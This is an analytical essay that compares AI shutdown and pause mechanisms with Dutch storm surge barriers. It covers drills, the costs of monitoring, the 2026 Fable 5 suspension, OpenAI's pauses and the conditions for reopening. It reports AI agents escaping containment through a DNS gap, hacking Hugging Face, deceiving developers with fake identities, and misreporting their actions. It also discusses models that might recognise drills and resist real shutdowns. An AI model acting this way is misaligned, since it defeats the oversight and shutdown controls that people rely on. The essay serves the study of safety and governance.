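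| 5. Unannounced drill | Time from alert to reply, decision and stop; share stopped; recovery afterwards | Nobody replies, the team wrongly clears the alert, or the stop is late or incomplete | A live activity and the staff on call |

In the table exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching any equipment. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, provides good questions for it. Where did the incident start? What is the least disruptive way to halt it? Who controls that mechanism, how can others reach them, and how will anyone verify the result? That person may work for a cloud provider or a network company, so the exercise should include outsiders. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School tells Hall that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch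 system work. A table exercise is a cheap way to check whether the policies make sense.

Stopping one workload needs a test even if the cutoff itself is easy. Michael Vermeer of RAND, also quoted by Hall, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. It is harder to know that it was the right cable and that nothing is still running elsewhere. The company should therefore confirm the stop from power use or network traffic as well as from the shutdown software's report. The acceptable number of processes still running depends on the hazard, and it should be zero for agents that can copy themselves.

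The regional test checks whether another data centre takes over the traffic when one is shut down. Engineers design large online services to do this so that they stay up during an ordinary outage, but in a shutdown it would keep the dangerous model running. The company could hold this test when demand is lowest, much as the Dutch use the turn of the tide.

Moving customers to an older model tests their preparation as much as the company's. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Many customers will have adjusted their software to the newer model and may not have tried it with any other. A company could reasonably start with volunteers and include hospitals and utilities only after they have tested their own backups. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider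 a move to an earlier version, among other measures, so a company would benefit from knowing whether it can make that move.

The unannounced drill covers the alerting and mobilising that a planned test leaves out. At OpenAI, for example, an organiser could send the on-call teams a staged alert that they have no good reason to dismiss, and see whether they pause the activity within 30 minutes. A few people have to know about the drill so that they can call it off if a real incident starts. The main danger is that staff begin to assume alarms are drills, so the organisers should keep unannounced drills rare and reveal them only after the team has paused the activity.

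### When a real outage counts as a test

A company could run fewer drills by counting real events toward the total, as the Environment Agency does. It should count an event only for the steps that the event exercised.

An accidental outage shows how services that depend on the system cope without it, so it can replace part of the regional test or the move to an older model. It does not test whether people would have decided to stop the system or whether the stopping mechanism would have worked.

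Sometimes an outage is evidence that a shutdown would fail. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the electricity grid and kept running on backup power. The operators would count this as a success, but both events were failed tests of any plan to stop an AI by cutting it off from the grid.

Deliberate shutdowns are more informative. When the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company suspended two models for everyone. This may have passed as a test of stopping a model completely, but it failed as a test of stopping one only for some users. OpenAI's training pauses are also useful evidence if the company recorded how long each one took and what kept running. Amodei's proposed hold on every new model would provide regular practice in pausing internal use, though not in responding to an alarm.

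### When a model recognises the drill

The sea behaves the same whether or not a closure is a test, but an AI agent might recognise a drill and let the company shut it down, then resist a real shutdown.

Whether the agent recognises a test matters only for results that depend on its behaviour, such as whether it hides from monitors, copies itself elsewhere or tampers with the shutdown software. If staff cut the power to a machine, it stops whatever the agent believes, so the measured shutdown time is still valid.

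Suppose a company holds 100 drills and the agent never resists. At 95% confidence, the chance that it would resist a real shutdown seems to be below 3%. But if the agent recognised 80 of the drills as drills and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 20 are informative, and the limit rises to about 14%. If it recognised all of them, the company has learned nothing about real shutdowns. The company also cannot reliably count the recognised drills, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what it is doing.

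One remedy is to make drills look like ordinary operations. A company can stop agents at random times during real work, for no reason that the agent can see. If real shutdowns begin the same way, the agent has few clues to distinguish them from drills. Staged incidents are harder to disguise, because someone has to invent the circumstances.

The company can also test the mechanism by instructing an agent in a sealed environment to avoid being stopped, then measuring how often it succeeds. It would matter less whether the agent recognised the drill, because its task is to resist. This is the closest AI equivalent to testing a gate under storm load, since stopping a cooperative agent is like closing a gate in calm water.

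Such a test is risky. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, so the company should use isolated machines and start with weaker models. An agent that is only following instructions may also resist shutdown less than one pursuing its own goal, so a failed shutdown in this test is more informative than a successful one.

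## Counting the cost of closing

A storm surge barrier costs something while it stands open and something more each time it closes. At the Oosterschelde the first cost is probably much larger, although people notice the closures. AI companies now have both kinds of cost too. In June 2026 Anthropic and its customers bore the second kind when a service was shut down completely.

### What the open barrier does to the estuary

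The Oosterschelde barrier changes the estuary even in calm weather, because its piers and sills narrow the mouth and let in less water on each tide. Deltares reports that the tide inside now rises and falls less, the currents are slower, and hardly any sediment passes through the barrier.

The Dutch call the result "sand hunger". Waves wash sand off the tidal flats and into the channels. Strong currents used to carry it back up, but the weaker ones don't carry enough, and almost no sand arrives from the sea. The flats erode, leaving less room for the birds that feed on them at low tide. Thirty years after construction, the estuary was still far from a new balance, so the erosion was set to continue. Dredgers can rebuild a flat with sand from elsewhere, but they would have to keep doing so because the currents would still be too weak to maintain it.

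The designers knew that the barrier would weaken the tide. They also built two dams at the back of the estuary, the Philipsdam and the Oesterdam, partly to make the basin smaller, so that the water coming through the gates would raise its level more. The dams also gave ships a tide-free route between Antwerp and the Rhine. The barrier did preserve the salt water that mussel and oyster farmers depend on, but according to Deltares, the designers did not foresee all of its effects.

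The open barrier's effect on the tides matters so much because it accumulates. The estuary has about 705 high waters a year, and a storm closure usually cuts off one or two of them. If the open barrier reduced the exchange of water by only 1% on every tide, the yearly loss would equal about seven whole tides.

Maintenance is also expensive. Deltares put it at €10 million to €18 million a year, which works out to between €12 million and €22 million for each of the 26 closures in just over 31 years. Nearly all of the annual cost would be due even in a year without storms.

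The Maeslant barrier avoids most of the environmental harm. Its two gates rest in docks on the banks and leave the channel clear, while the Oosterschelde barrier's piers stand in the current all year. Because the channel stays clear, Deltares considers the Maeslant barrier's long-term effect on the surrounding water small.

### What one closure costs

When the Oosterschelde gates are down, the tide inside stops. The team aims to hold the water at about 1 m above NAP. Flats below that level, which the falling tide would normally uncover, stay under water, and the birds cannot feed there. Missing one low tide probably does them little harm.

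The operators keep the harm small mainly by closing late, reopening once the sea has dropped to the level inside, and using the highest threshold the dikes allow. They also test each gate once a month and raise it quickly, so the test hardly affects the tide.

Limiting the permitted reasons for closure also helps, because once a gate exists, people will think of other uses for it, and every extra use adds to the burden of closures. In September 1998 a water board asked for the barrier to close so that its pumps could drain rainwater into the estuary and keep the city of Breda from flooding. Rijkswaterstaat closed it, and the authorities later argued about the decision. Deltares writes that the rules allow closures only against storm surges, although Rijkswaterstaat makes an exception for extremely polluted water. The Maeslant barrier may not close even to stop an oil spill in the port from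 reaching the sea.

#### Ships at Rotterdam

About 250 ships pass the Maeslant barrier on an average day, half of them seagoing and half inland vessels. If they arrive evenly and the barrier closes for T hours, it delays 250 × T / 24 ships, and each waits T / 2 hours on average. The total delay in ship-hours is therefore about

5.2 × T²

A six-hour closure causes about 190 ship-hours of delay, and a 12-hour closure causes 750. Doubling the length of a closure quadruples the delay, so reopening promptly is valuable. The formula leaves out the time needed to clear the queue, which adds to the delay, and advance notice, which reduces it by letting captains leave earlier or slow down.

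A reputation for being closed would hurt the port more than occasional delays. Deltares found no major harm to the port so far, because the barrier closes no more than about once a year, including the annual test. By 2050 storms may close it once every four years, and shippers might begin to think of the barrier as a lock. The port has since expanded seawards, which reduces that risk.

Rijkswaterstaat once accepted the cost of a closure partly to gain experience. By 2007 the Maeslant barrier had never closed in a storm, so the agency lowered the closing threshold from 3 m to 2.60 m for that season. The barrier closed that November.

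#### Mud for Venice's marshes

A closure of the MOSE barrier at Venice lasts four to five hours on average, so three to five closures a year add up to at most 25 hours, or 0.3% of the time. That percentage understates the effect on the lagoon's salt marshes. A marsh keeps up with a rising sea only if water carries mud onto it, and the barrier closes during the storms that stir up mud and bring the high water that spreads it over the marsh.

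If half of a marsh's mud arrives on ten storm tides a year and the barrier shuts out four of them, the marsh loses a fifth of its yearly supply, even though the barrier is closed for less than a day in total. The real share depends on the marsh and the storms, but a low closing threshold like Venice's makes the problem worse.

The same can be true of an AI service. Security teams that use a model to find and repair flaws may need it most during a wave of attacks, which is also when a government is most likely to suspend it. Counting only the hours of lost service would miss most of the resulting harm.

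### The standing cost of watching an AI system

Monitoring an AI uses computing power on every run, whether or not anything goes wrong, just as a barrier's piers obstruct the current even when its gates are open. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson links the figure to internal research, so it may not apply to the models the public uses.

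A company with a fixed number of chips would use one-sixth of them for monitoring, since every 100 chips doing monitored work require another 20 to monitor them. Over a year, that is as much computing as the company would lose by stopping the monitored work for 61 days. It would lose less than a quarter as much in a two-week pause. This comparison covers only chips, and a pause also keeps researchers waiting.

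OpenAI limits the overhead by monitoring in stages. In a hypothetical example, detectors screen all the activity, using 2% as much computing power as the activity itself. Automated investigators then examine what the detectors flag, using three times as much computing power as the flagged activity. If the detectors flag 6% of the activity, the total overhead is 2% + 18% = 20%. Flagging half as much would cut the overhead to 11%, but some real incidents would never reach the investigators.

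The losses go beyond computing power. OpenAI says its stricter security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, engineers still had not moved many Astra workloads to safer environments. OpenAI's rule of pausing a run unless someone can clear the alert will also sometimes stop legitimate work.

Anthropic's customers bear part of the standing cost when their requests are blocked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic's classifiers, small AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. This leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than at any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards,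 a change it says has real costs with customers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and three days later neither was available. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

#### From one bypass to a worldwide closure

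Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon alerted the government. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the danger only as a "national security threat".

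The Commerce Department's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that Anthropic was disabling both models for everyone. The order applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

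The order divided people by nationality because export-control law does, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital could not. The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the question as unsettled.

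On 26 June the department let selected partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. This partial setting was workable because Anthropic could check a list of organisations much more easily than passports, but it took two weeks to arrive. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July, less than 19 days after the order.

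#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same, but officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). David Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused (Fortune, 2026, in a separate report). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* also mentions a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

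Anthropic objected that this was a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. If that were enough to recall a model, it said, no company could release a new one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The letter gave no details of the concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that the government had not published the order or its reasons, which led some to suspect that it was singling Anthropic out.

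The evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. In its later tests, three other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but cybersecurity experts told the administration much the same in an open letter. If they are right, the suspension removed almost none of the ability that worried the government, because anyone could get it from other models.

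The government still had reason to be concerned. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for a broad release, so a report that someone had got past Fable's safeguards deserved a quick response. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argues more harshly that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, people will eventually believe it. If a hostile group really had access to Mythos 5, that was a separate problem, which could be addressed by restricting Mythos to known partners but not by improving Fable's filter.

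#### What it cost

The clearest evidence of harm to a customer comes from a lawsuit. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, has Canadian developers based in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June and said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). This is Legion's own claim, and it does not establish how much money the company lost. Legion could still use Anthropic's other models.

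Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's share prospectus, lists the June suspension among the government actions that Anthropic says could damage its business, but gives no figure for the cost. The prospectus mentions possible "material revenue losses", but that phrase follows a description of the Pentagon dispute in February, so it is not evidence of what the suspension cost.

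The other figures are forecasts. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), from a forecasting firm, compares its estimates before and during the suspension:

| | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of selling shares to the public by 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Low estimate of market value 90 days after the sale | $750 billion | $627 billion |

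FutureSearch expected no effect on revenue, mainly because customers could still use the older models. It saw more risk of a delayed share sale and a low valuation, but estimated that half to three-quarters of this damage disappeared once the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected during the suspension, so the delay did not happen.

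Small differences between two such forecasts mean little. FutureSearch's most useful argument is that investors now have a precedent for the government switching off the company's best product. The lasting cost of a closure may come from people expecting another one, and Rotterdam's port has a similar worry about ships.

The suspension probably did little damage for its length, because few customers could have come to depend on a three-day-old model and an older one was ready to replace it. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus. When work moved to Opus, Anthropic lost about half of its output revenue from that work, and the customer got a weaker model at half the price. Suspending a model that hospitals had used for a year, with nothing to replace it, would have done far more damage. That is a good reason to complete the tests before a release.

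The suspension also left users with a small but lasting inconvenience. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Other models apparently share the problem that the classifier addresses.

### Settings between open and shut

The government described a hazard that involved one way of prompting one model. Its order covered every foreign national, and Anthropic had to cut off everyone else too because it had no narrower setting that would comply. The people in charge of a gate like this know that closing it stops far more than anyone intended, so they have a reason to wait. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused to withdraw the model when asked. Anthropic disagreed about the danger, but it also stood to lose its newest product three days after launch, while it was preparing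 to sell shares to the public.

The cost-loss rule, under which a full closure is worthwhile when the probability of harm p exceeds C / L, also shows how much a partial setting can help. If a partial setting costs a share k of the full cost and stops a share e of the hazard, it is better than staying open when

p > (k / e) × (C / L)

The figures below are invented for a model that might help an attacker break into computers, with C / L at 10%.

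| Setting | Share of the full cost | Share of the hazard stopped | Better than staying open when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every user's speed | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Disable one capability | 5% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Fall back to an older model | 30% | 80% | 3.8% |
| Suspend the model | 100% | 100% | 10% |

An operator who can only suspend the model should wait until the probability of harm reaches 10%. With all four settings, the operator should disable the capability at 0.7%, move to the older model at 25%, and suspend the model at 35%. The operator therefore responds much earlier and suspends the model less often.

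Between 10% and 35%, the operator with four settings lets 20% or 30% of the hazard continue, whereas the operator with only one would have stopped all of it. Letting some continue has the lower expected loss if the estimates are right. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, or if nobody knows how much of the hazard the partial setting stops, it would be safer to suspend the model sooner.

Throttling (slowing the model or limiting how much each user can do) looks poor in the table, but it would do better against harm proportional to use. It could also help while people investigate a misbehaving agent. If an agent were slowed to a tenth of its speed the moment OpenAI paged its teams, it would do only three minutes of work in the 30 minutes they have to clear the alert. A false alarm would then lose 27 minutes of work.

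Disabling one capability is usually the least disruptive setting, if the developer can separate the dangerous capability from the rest. Withdrawing a tool such as code execution can be quick. Filtering out a kind of answer is harder, and Anthropic's new classifier took about two weeks. In the meantime the company could perhaps have blocked every request about computer security, but the government might not have accepted another filter when the complaint was that someone had got past the existing ones.

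Falling back to an older model lets most customers keep working, and Anthropic now does this for single requests. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is notified. A false alarm therefore leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. But Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, so falling back to it would not have prevented the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

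Barrier engineers have less freedom here. The Oosterschelde team cannot leave a few gates open during a storm to spare the estuary, because doing so could damage the seabed. Partial openings are possible in calmer conditions. When the Haringvliet sluices, another part of the Delta Works, shut out the sea in the early 1970s, the estuary behind them became a freshwater lake. Marine life died, and salmon and sea trout could no longer reach the rivers. In 2015 the government decided to leave the sluices slightly open when conditions allow, starting at the end of 2018. Water companies had to move some of their intakes, and Rijkswaterstaat must keep measuring how far the salt spreads.

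A developer that wants a partial setting also has to prepare it before an emergency. If the setting limits access by who the users are, the developer has to know which organisations it can verify and agree with the government on which of them may keep access. If Anthropic and the Commerce Department had already agreed the 26 June list by 12 June, the security teams on it need not have lost Mythos 5 at all.

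## Deciding when to reopen

Operators can open a storm surge barrier once the sea has fallen to the level of the water inside. They also check the forecast for the next high water, which comes about twelve and a half hours after the last. If that level is safe, the barrier can stay open. If not, they can let some water out around low tide but must close the barrier again before the sea rises.

A storm surge barrier can reopen once the water falls. Many AI hazards do not recede on their own, so a person has to judge whether the repair is good enough to restart the system. OpenAI made that judgement several times between July and November 2026, and one of its models escaped again within a month of the most important restart.

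### When the water behind the gate is the problem

The river keeps flowing while the Maeslant barrier is shut, so waiting too long can flood Rotterdam from behind. Suppose the river brings in Q cubic metres a second, the closed-off water covers A square metres, and it can rise another h metres before it does damage. The gates can then stay shut for

t = h × A / Q seconds

In a made-up example, the water behind a closed barrier covers 100 km² and can rise 1 m safely. A river flow of 1,750 m³/s would fill that space in 16 hours, and a flow of 12,280 m³/s would fill it in little more than two. The second figure is the highest flow at the German border in the records used in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017). The real barrier can stay closed longer than this at high flows because only part of the Rhine passes Rotterdam.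 The operators can also let water out whenever the river side is higher than the sea.

Pressure also builds up behind an AI pause. Researchers wait, customers look at rival products, and security teams go without a tool. Unlike high river water behind a barrier, most of this pressure is commercial and is not a safety reason to reopen. But it makes a premature reopening more likely, and a small, controlled release can relieve it. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved Astra workloads to more secure environments, so the research most useful for ending the pause could proceed during it.

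### A second storm within a month

After a closure, the barrier may soon have to close again. If the first storm damaged it, a second could arrive before engineers finish the repair. Van den Brink and de Goederen estimated how often the Maeslant barrier would have to close twice within a month.

The researchers could not answer this from the measured record. Since 1888 the sea at Hoek van Holland, near the barrier, has passed 3 m only ten times (after correction for sea level rise), and the two closest events were 1.2 years apart. They therefore used simulated weather from seasonal forecasts. A European forecasting centre produces dozens of these every month, each up to seven months long. After the first month, a forecast depends little on the weather it started from, so the rest can be treated as a realistic alternative season. The researchers discarded the first month of each forecast,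 joined the remaining half-years in pairs and obtained 6,282 years of wind and air pressure data. They used a model of the North Sea to convert these data into water levels, then added the effect of the river and made a small correction to match the measured record.

Even 6,282 years contained only 30 cases in which the water passed 3 m twice within a month. The researchers got a larger sample by counting at 2.5 m, where they found 1,228 pairs within four weeks and 601 within one week. The number of pairs fell exponentially as they raised the threshold, so they could convert the counts to 3 m by multiplying them by

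exp(−0.5 / 0.145) ≈ 0.032

That leaves about 39 pairs within four weeks and 19 within one week. The published estimates are one double closure within a month every 150 years (95% range 70 to 390) and one within a week every 330 years (150 to 810).

If closures were independent and came once in ten years, one in 120 would be followed by another within a month, and a double closure would happen about once in 1,200 years. In the simulated weather, double closures are roughly eight times as common because storms cluster and most come in winter, so about one closure in 15 is followed by another within a month. If one closure in 20 (an invented figure) caused damage that took a month to repair, a second storm would arrive during the repair after one closure in 300. That alone would use up a third of the 1% failure probability that Dutch law allows.

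The problem will get worse as the sea rises. Double closures become twice as frequent with every 10 cm of rise, and single closures with every 18 cm.

AI incidents probably cluster too, though for a different reason. Models that share a training method and a network also share weaknesses, so an incident in one suggests that more may follow. The stopping mechanism therefore needs to be working before anything restarts.

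### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI closed several gates in the summer of 2026 and reopened them at different times.

- July: Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls and others needed changes first.
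- 7 August: Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI halted the Astra work that fell short of its stricter controls.
- By 18 August: The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- 28 August: It restarted the large run.
- 1 September: It announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, while it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

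OpenAI decided whether to resume each workload by checking whether it met the new requirements for isolation and monitoring. Engineers can check this condition, and it does not depend on a date. Executives gave no estimate of the delay, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, and OpenAI's Mia Glaese said on 18 August that things were still far from back to normal. But OpenAI's own staff decided which workloads passed. Fortune pointed out at the time that outsiders could hardly judge the new safeguards, because OpenAI had not yet published a full account of what had gone wrong.

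That account came on 26 August, two days before the large run restarted. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two independent research firms published their own findings the same day. OpenAI also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, help validate its understanding of the incident. These external checks covered the July break-in and could not establish whether the rebuilt training environment would hold. The public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the new requirements were in place.

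The statement of 1 September gave more evidence. OpenAI had built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the break-in, and each test included targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, and Sol refused 59%.

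These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not said beforehand what scores would be good enough, so nobody could tell whether 80% would also have passed. The results were also for Astra, while the training run that had restarted four days earlier was for future versions of it. A good score for the finished model is only indirect evidence that its successor will behave well during training.

Outsiders had some part in the process. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* adds that government agencies and safety groups were to help test the model. Informing officials did not mean that OpenAI needed their agreement.

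A less favourable outside result appeared on 28 September, after the model had been released as GPT-6 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two sets of tests covered different situations, so both may be accurate. OpenAI's good results evidently did not carry over to every other situation, which would have been more useful to know before the release.

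### The gate closes again

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. This may not have been the model in that run. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the escaped model used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to consult an external chatbot about a research question.

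The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed on demand, and staff took far too long to notice or make up for the failure. The run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, although OpenAI's August procedure gave staff only half an hour to clear an alert or pause the run.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, covering training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. This time the company said that before resuming it would validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing, in which testers try to break out. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. These conditions are better than a date. However, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government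 sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a looser version, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and outsiders cannot check when a company has become confident.

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell slightly short on safety. The evidence, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), was that it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. A company can set a simple rule in advance that a new model must behave at least as well as its predecessor, but releasing one badly behaved model would then lower the bar for the next.

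Training and internal use resumed on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during the training of frontier models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company had also used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. A determined attempt to defeat the controls gives much better evidence than a list of them, but OpenAI still judged for itself whether they were adequate.

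GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). The most informative evidence about this release would be its scores on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, compared with both earlier models' scores. Jackson notes that OpenAI had planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so a reader would want to know what had changed.

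### Did the pause work?

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. It stopped the riskiest activities first, resumed work in stages, and held back its largest run until new requirements were in place. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. She thinks companies that slow down should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than fix the length of the delay in advance. OpenAI also stopped work again when it had to, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, a particularly embarrassing time to do so.

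The case against is that another escape followed the summer's reopening, and that the company with the most to gain from reopening made every decision. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 but that a private company should not make such decisions. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and a less careful company might give in to such pressure. OpenAI also has a poor record of telling outsiders about problems. One of its agents got past restrictions on an Australian government health-data portal in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September.

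Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that he considered the effort legitimate and that more researchers would have left without a pause. But he expected the pause's length and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. The companies disagreed about whether a pause was needed. A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made one unnecessary for its most capable models.

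The pause worked as a way to stop and make improvements, but OpenAI tested its automatic stop too little before restarting, and the stop did not work when it was needed. A staged alert before the restart might have revealed the fault, unless it arose afterwards. The lack of testing is a better criticism than the length of the pause. The September escape does not prove that two weeks was too short, because another month of the same work might also have missed the DNS gap.

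### Orders with no end

A government that orders an AI shutdown also has to decide when to end it. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets a company appeal an order but sets no criterion for ending one and no expiry date. The required audit checks whether the company has obeyed the order, not whether the danger has passed. A company that fixed the problem in the third week of a shutdown would have missed the 48-hour deadline for petitioning the Secretary. It could still go to court, but the bill does not require the court or the Secretary to lift an order once the company has repaired its system.

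The government's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a similar defect, since it contained no explanation of what Anthropic would have to fix.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, has most of what is missing. It would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including its development and internal use. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives these rules for ending an order:

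| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
| Conditions for ending the order | None required | The order must state them |
| Duty to end it | None | Once the conditions are met or the risk has passed |
| Continuing it | Happens by default | A final order needs a fresh finding of risk |
| Challenging it | Petition within 48 hours, court review within 60 days | Expedited hearing, in which the Secretary has to justify the order, and court review |

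The difference matters most when officials do nothing. The system then stays off under the Kill Switch Act, perhaps long after the reason for the shutdown has passed, but comes back on under the FRONTIER Act, perhaps while the hazard remains. The FRONTIER Act's default protects companies and users better, but it is risky when a system has a dangerous ability that will not go away in 90 days. The Secretary could renew the order, though each renewal would be another opportunity for lobbying.

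Congress could amend the Kill Switch Act to include the FRONTIER Act's stated conditions and its duty to end an order. For the most dangerous cases, an expiry date could trigger an independent review while the order stayed in force for a short, fixed period. Officials would then have to decide whether to end the order, which would not end automatically on the expiry date.

### A reopening procedure

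A company or government can prepare most of a reopening before it closes anything. Four parts seem essential.

The company should write its conditions for restarting before an incident happens. Before a storm surge barrier reopens, the sea should have fallen and the next high water should be safe. These conditions have rough equivalents for AI. Engineers should have found and fixed the cause of the shutdown, and the work about to restart should not recreate it. A third condition should be that a test alert stops a run within the time limit, to confirm that the shutdown mechanism works. If an incident is too unusual for the prepared conditions, the company should write new ones in the first days, before the pressure to reopen has built up.

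The standard for reopening should be stricter than the threshold for closing. The Oosterschelde barrier closes for a forecast of 3 m, but its operators do not raise the gates as soon as the sea drops to 2.99 m. Waiting for a lower level keeps small changes in the water from moving the gates up and down. Similarly, a company that pauses an AI model at five escape attempts per 1,000 runs should not restart it at 4.9.

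Adversarial testing can also provide a number to base the decision on. If a team working with constant effort finds eight serious flaws in the first week, four in the second and two in the third, and the pattern continues, about two remain. A condition for reopening might be two weeks of testing with no serious finding, at full effort so that the testers can't meet it by trying less hard.

**2. Work should resume in stages,** starting with tasks that have no internet access and can do little damage. Scale and tools should then be added separately, so that if something goes wrong, it is clear which change caused it. Like a barrier's clean record, a stage without incidents proves little. By the same 3/n rule, a next stage with twice as many runs as the clean one could still bring six incidents, and one with ten times as many could bring 30. Stages therefore help find problems while they are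 small, but they are safe only if the containment at each stage can withstand the incidents that the previous stage could not rule out.

**3. One named person should sign off on each reopening.** That person should record the evidence and any unmet condition in writing, and should not run the project that is waiting to restart. For the largest runs, an independent organisation should also have to test the new environment itself and agree to the reopening. The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verifiers who could do this and would have access to a developer's unredacted records. If security prevents the company from publishing everything immediately, it can publish the conditions and the verifier's decision first and the details later.

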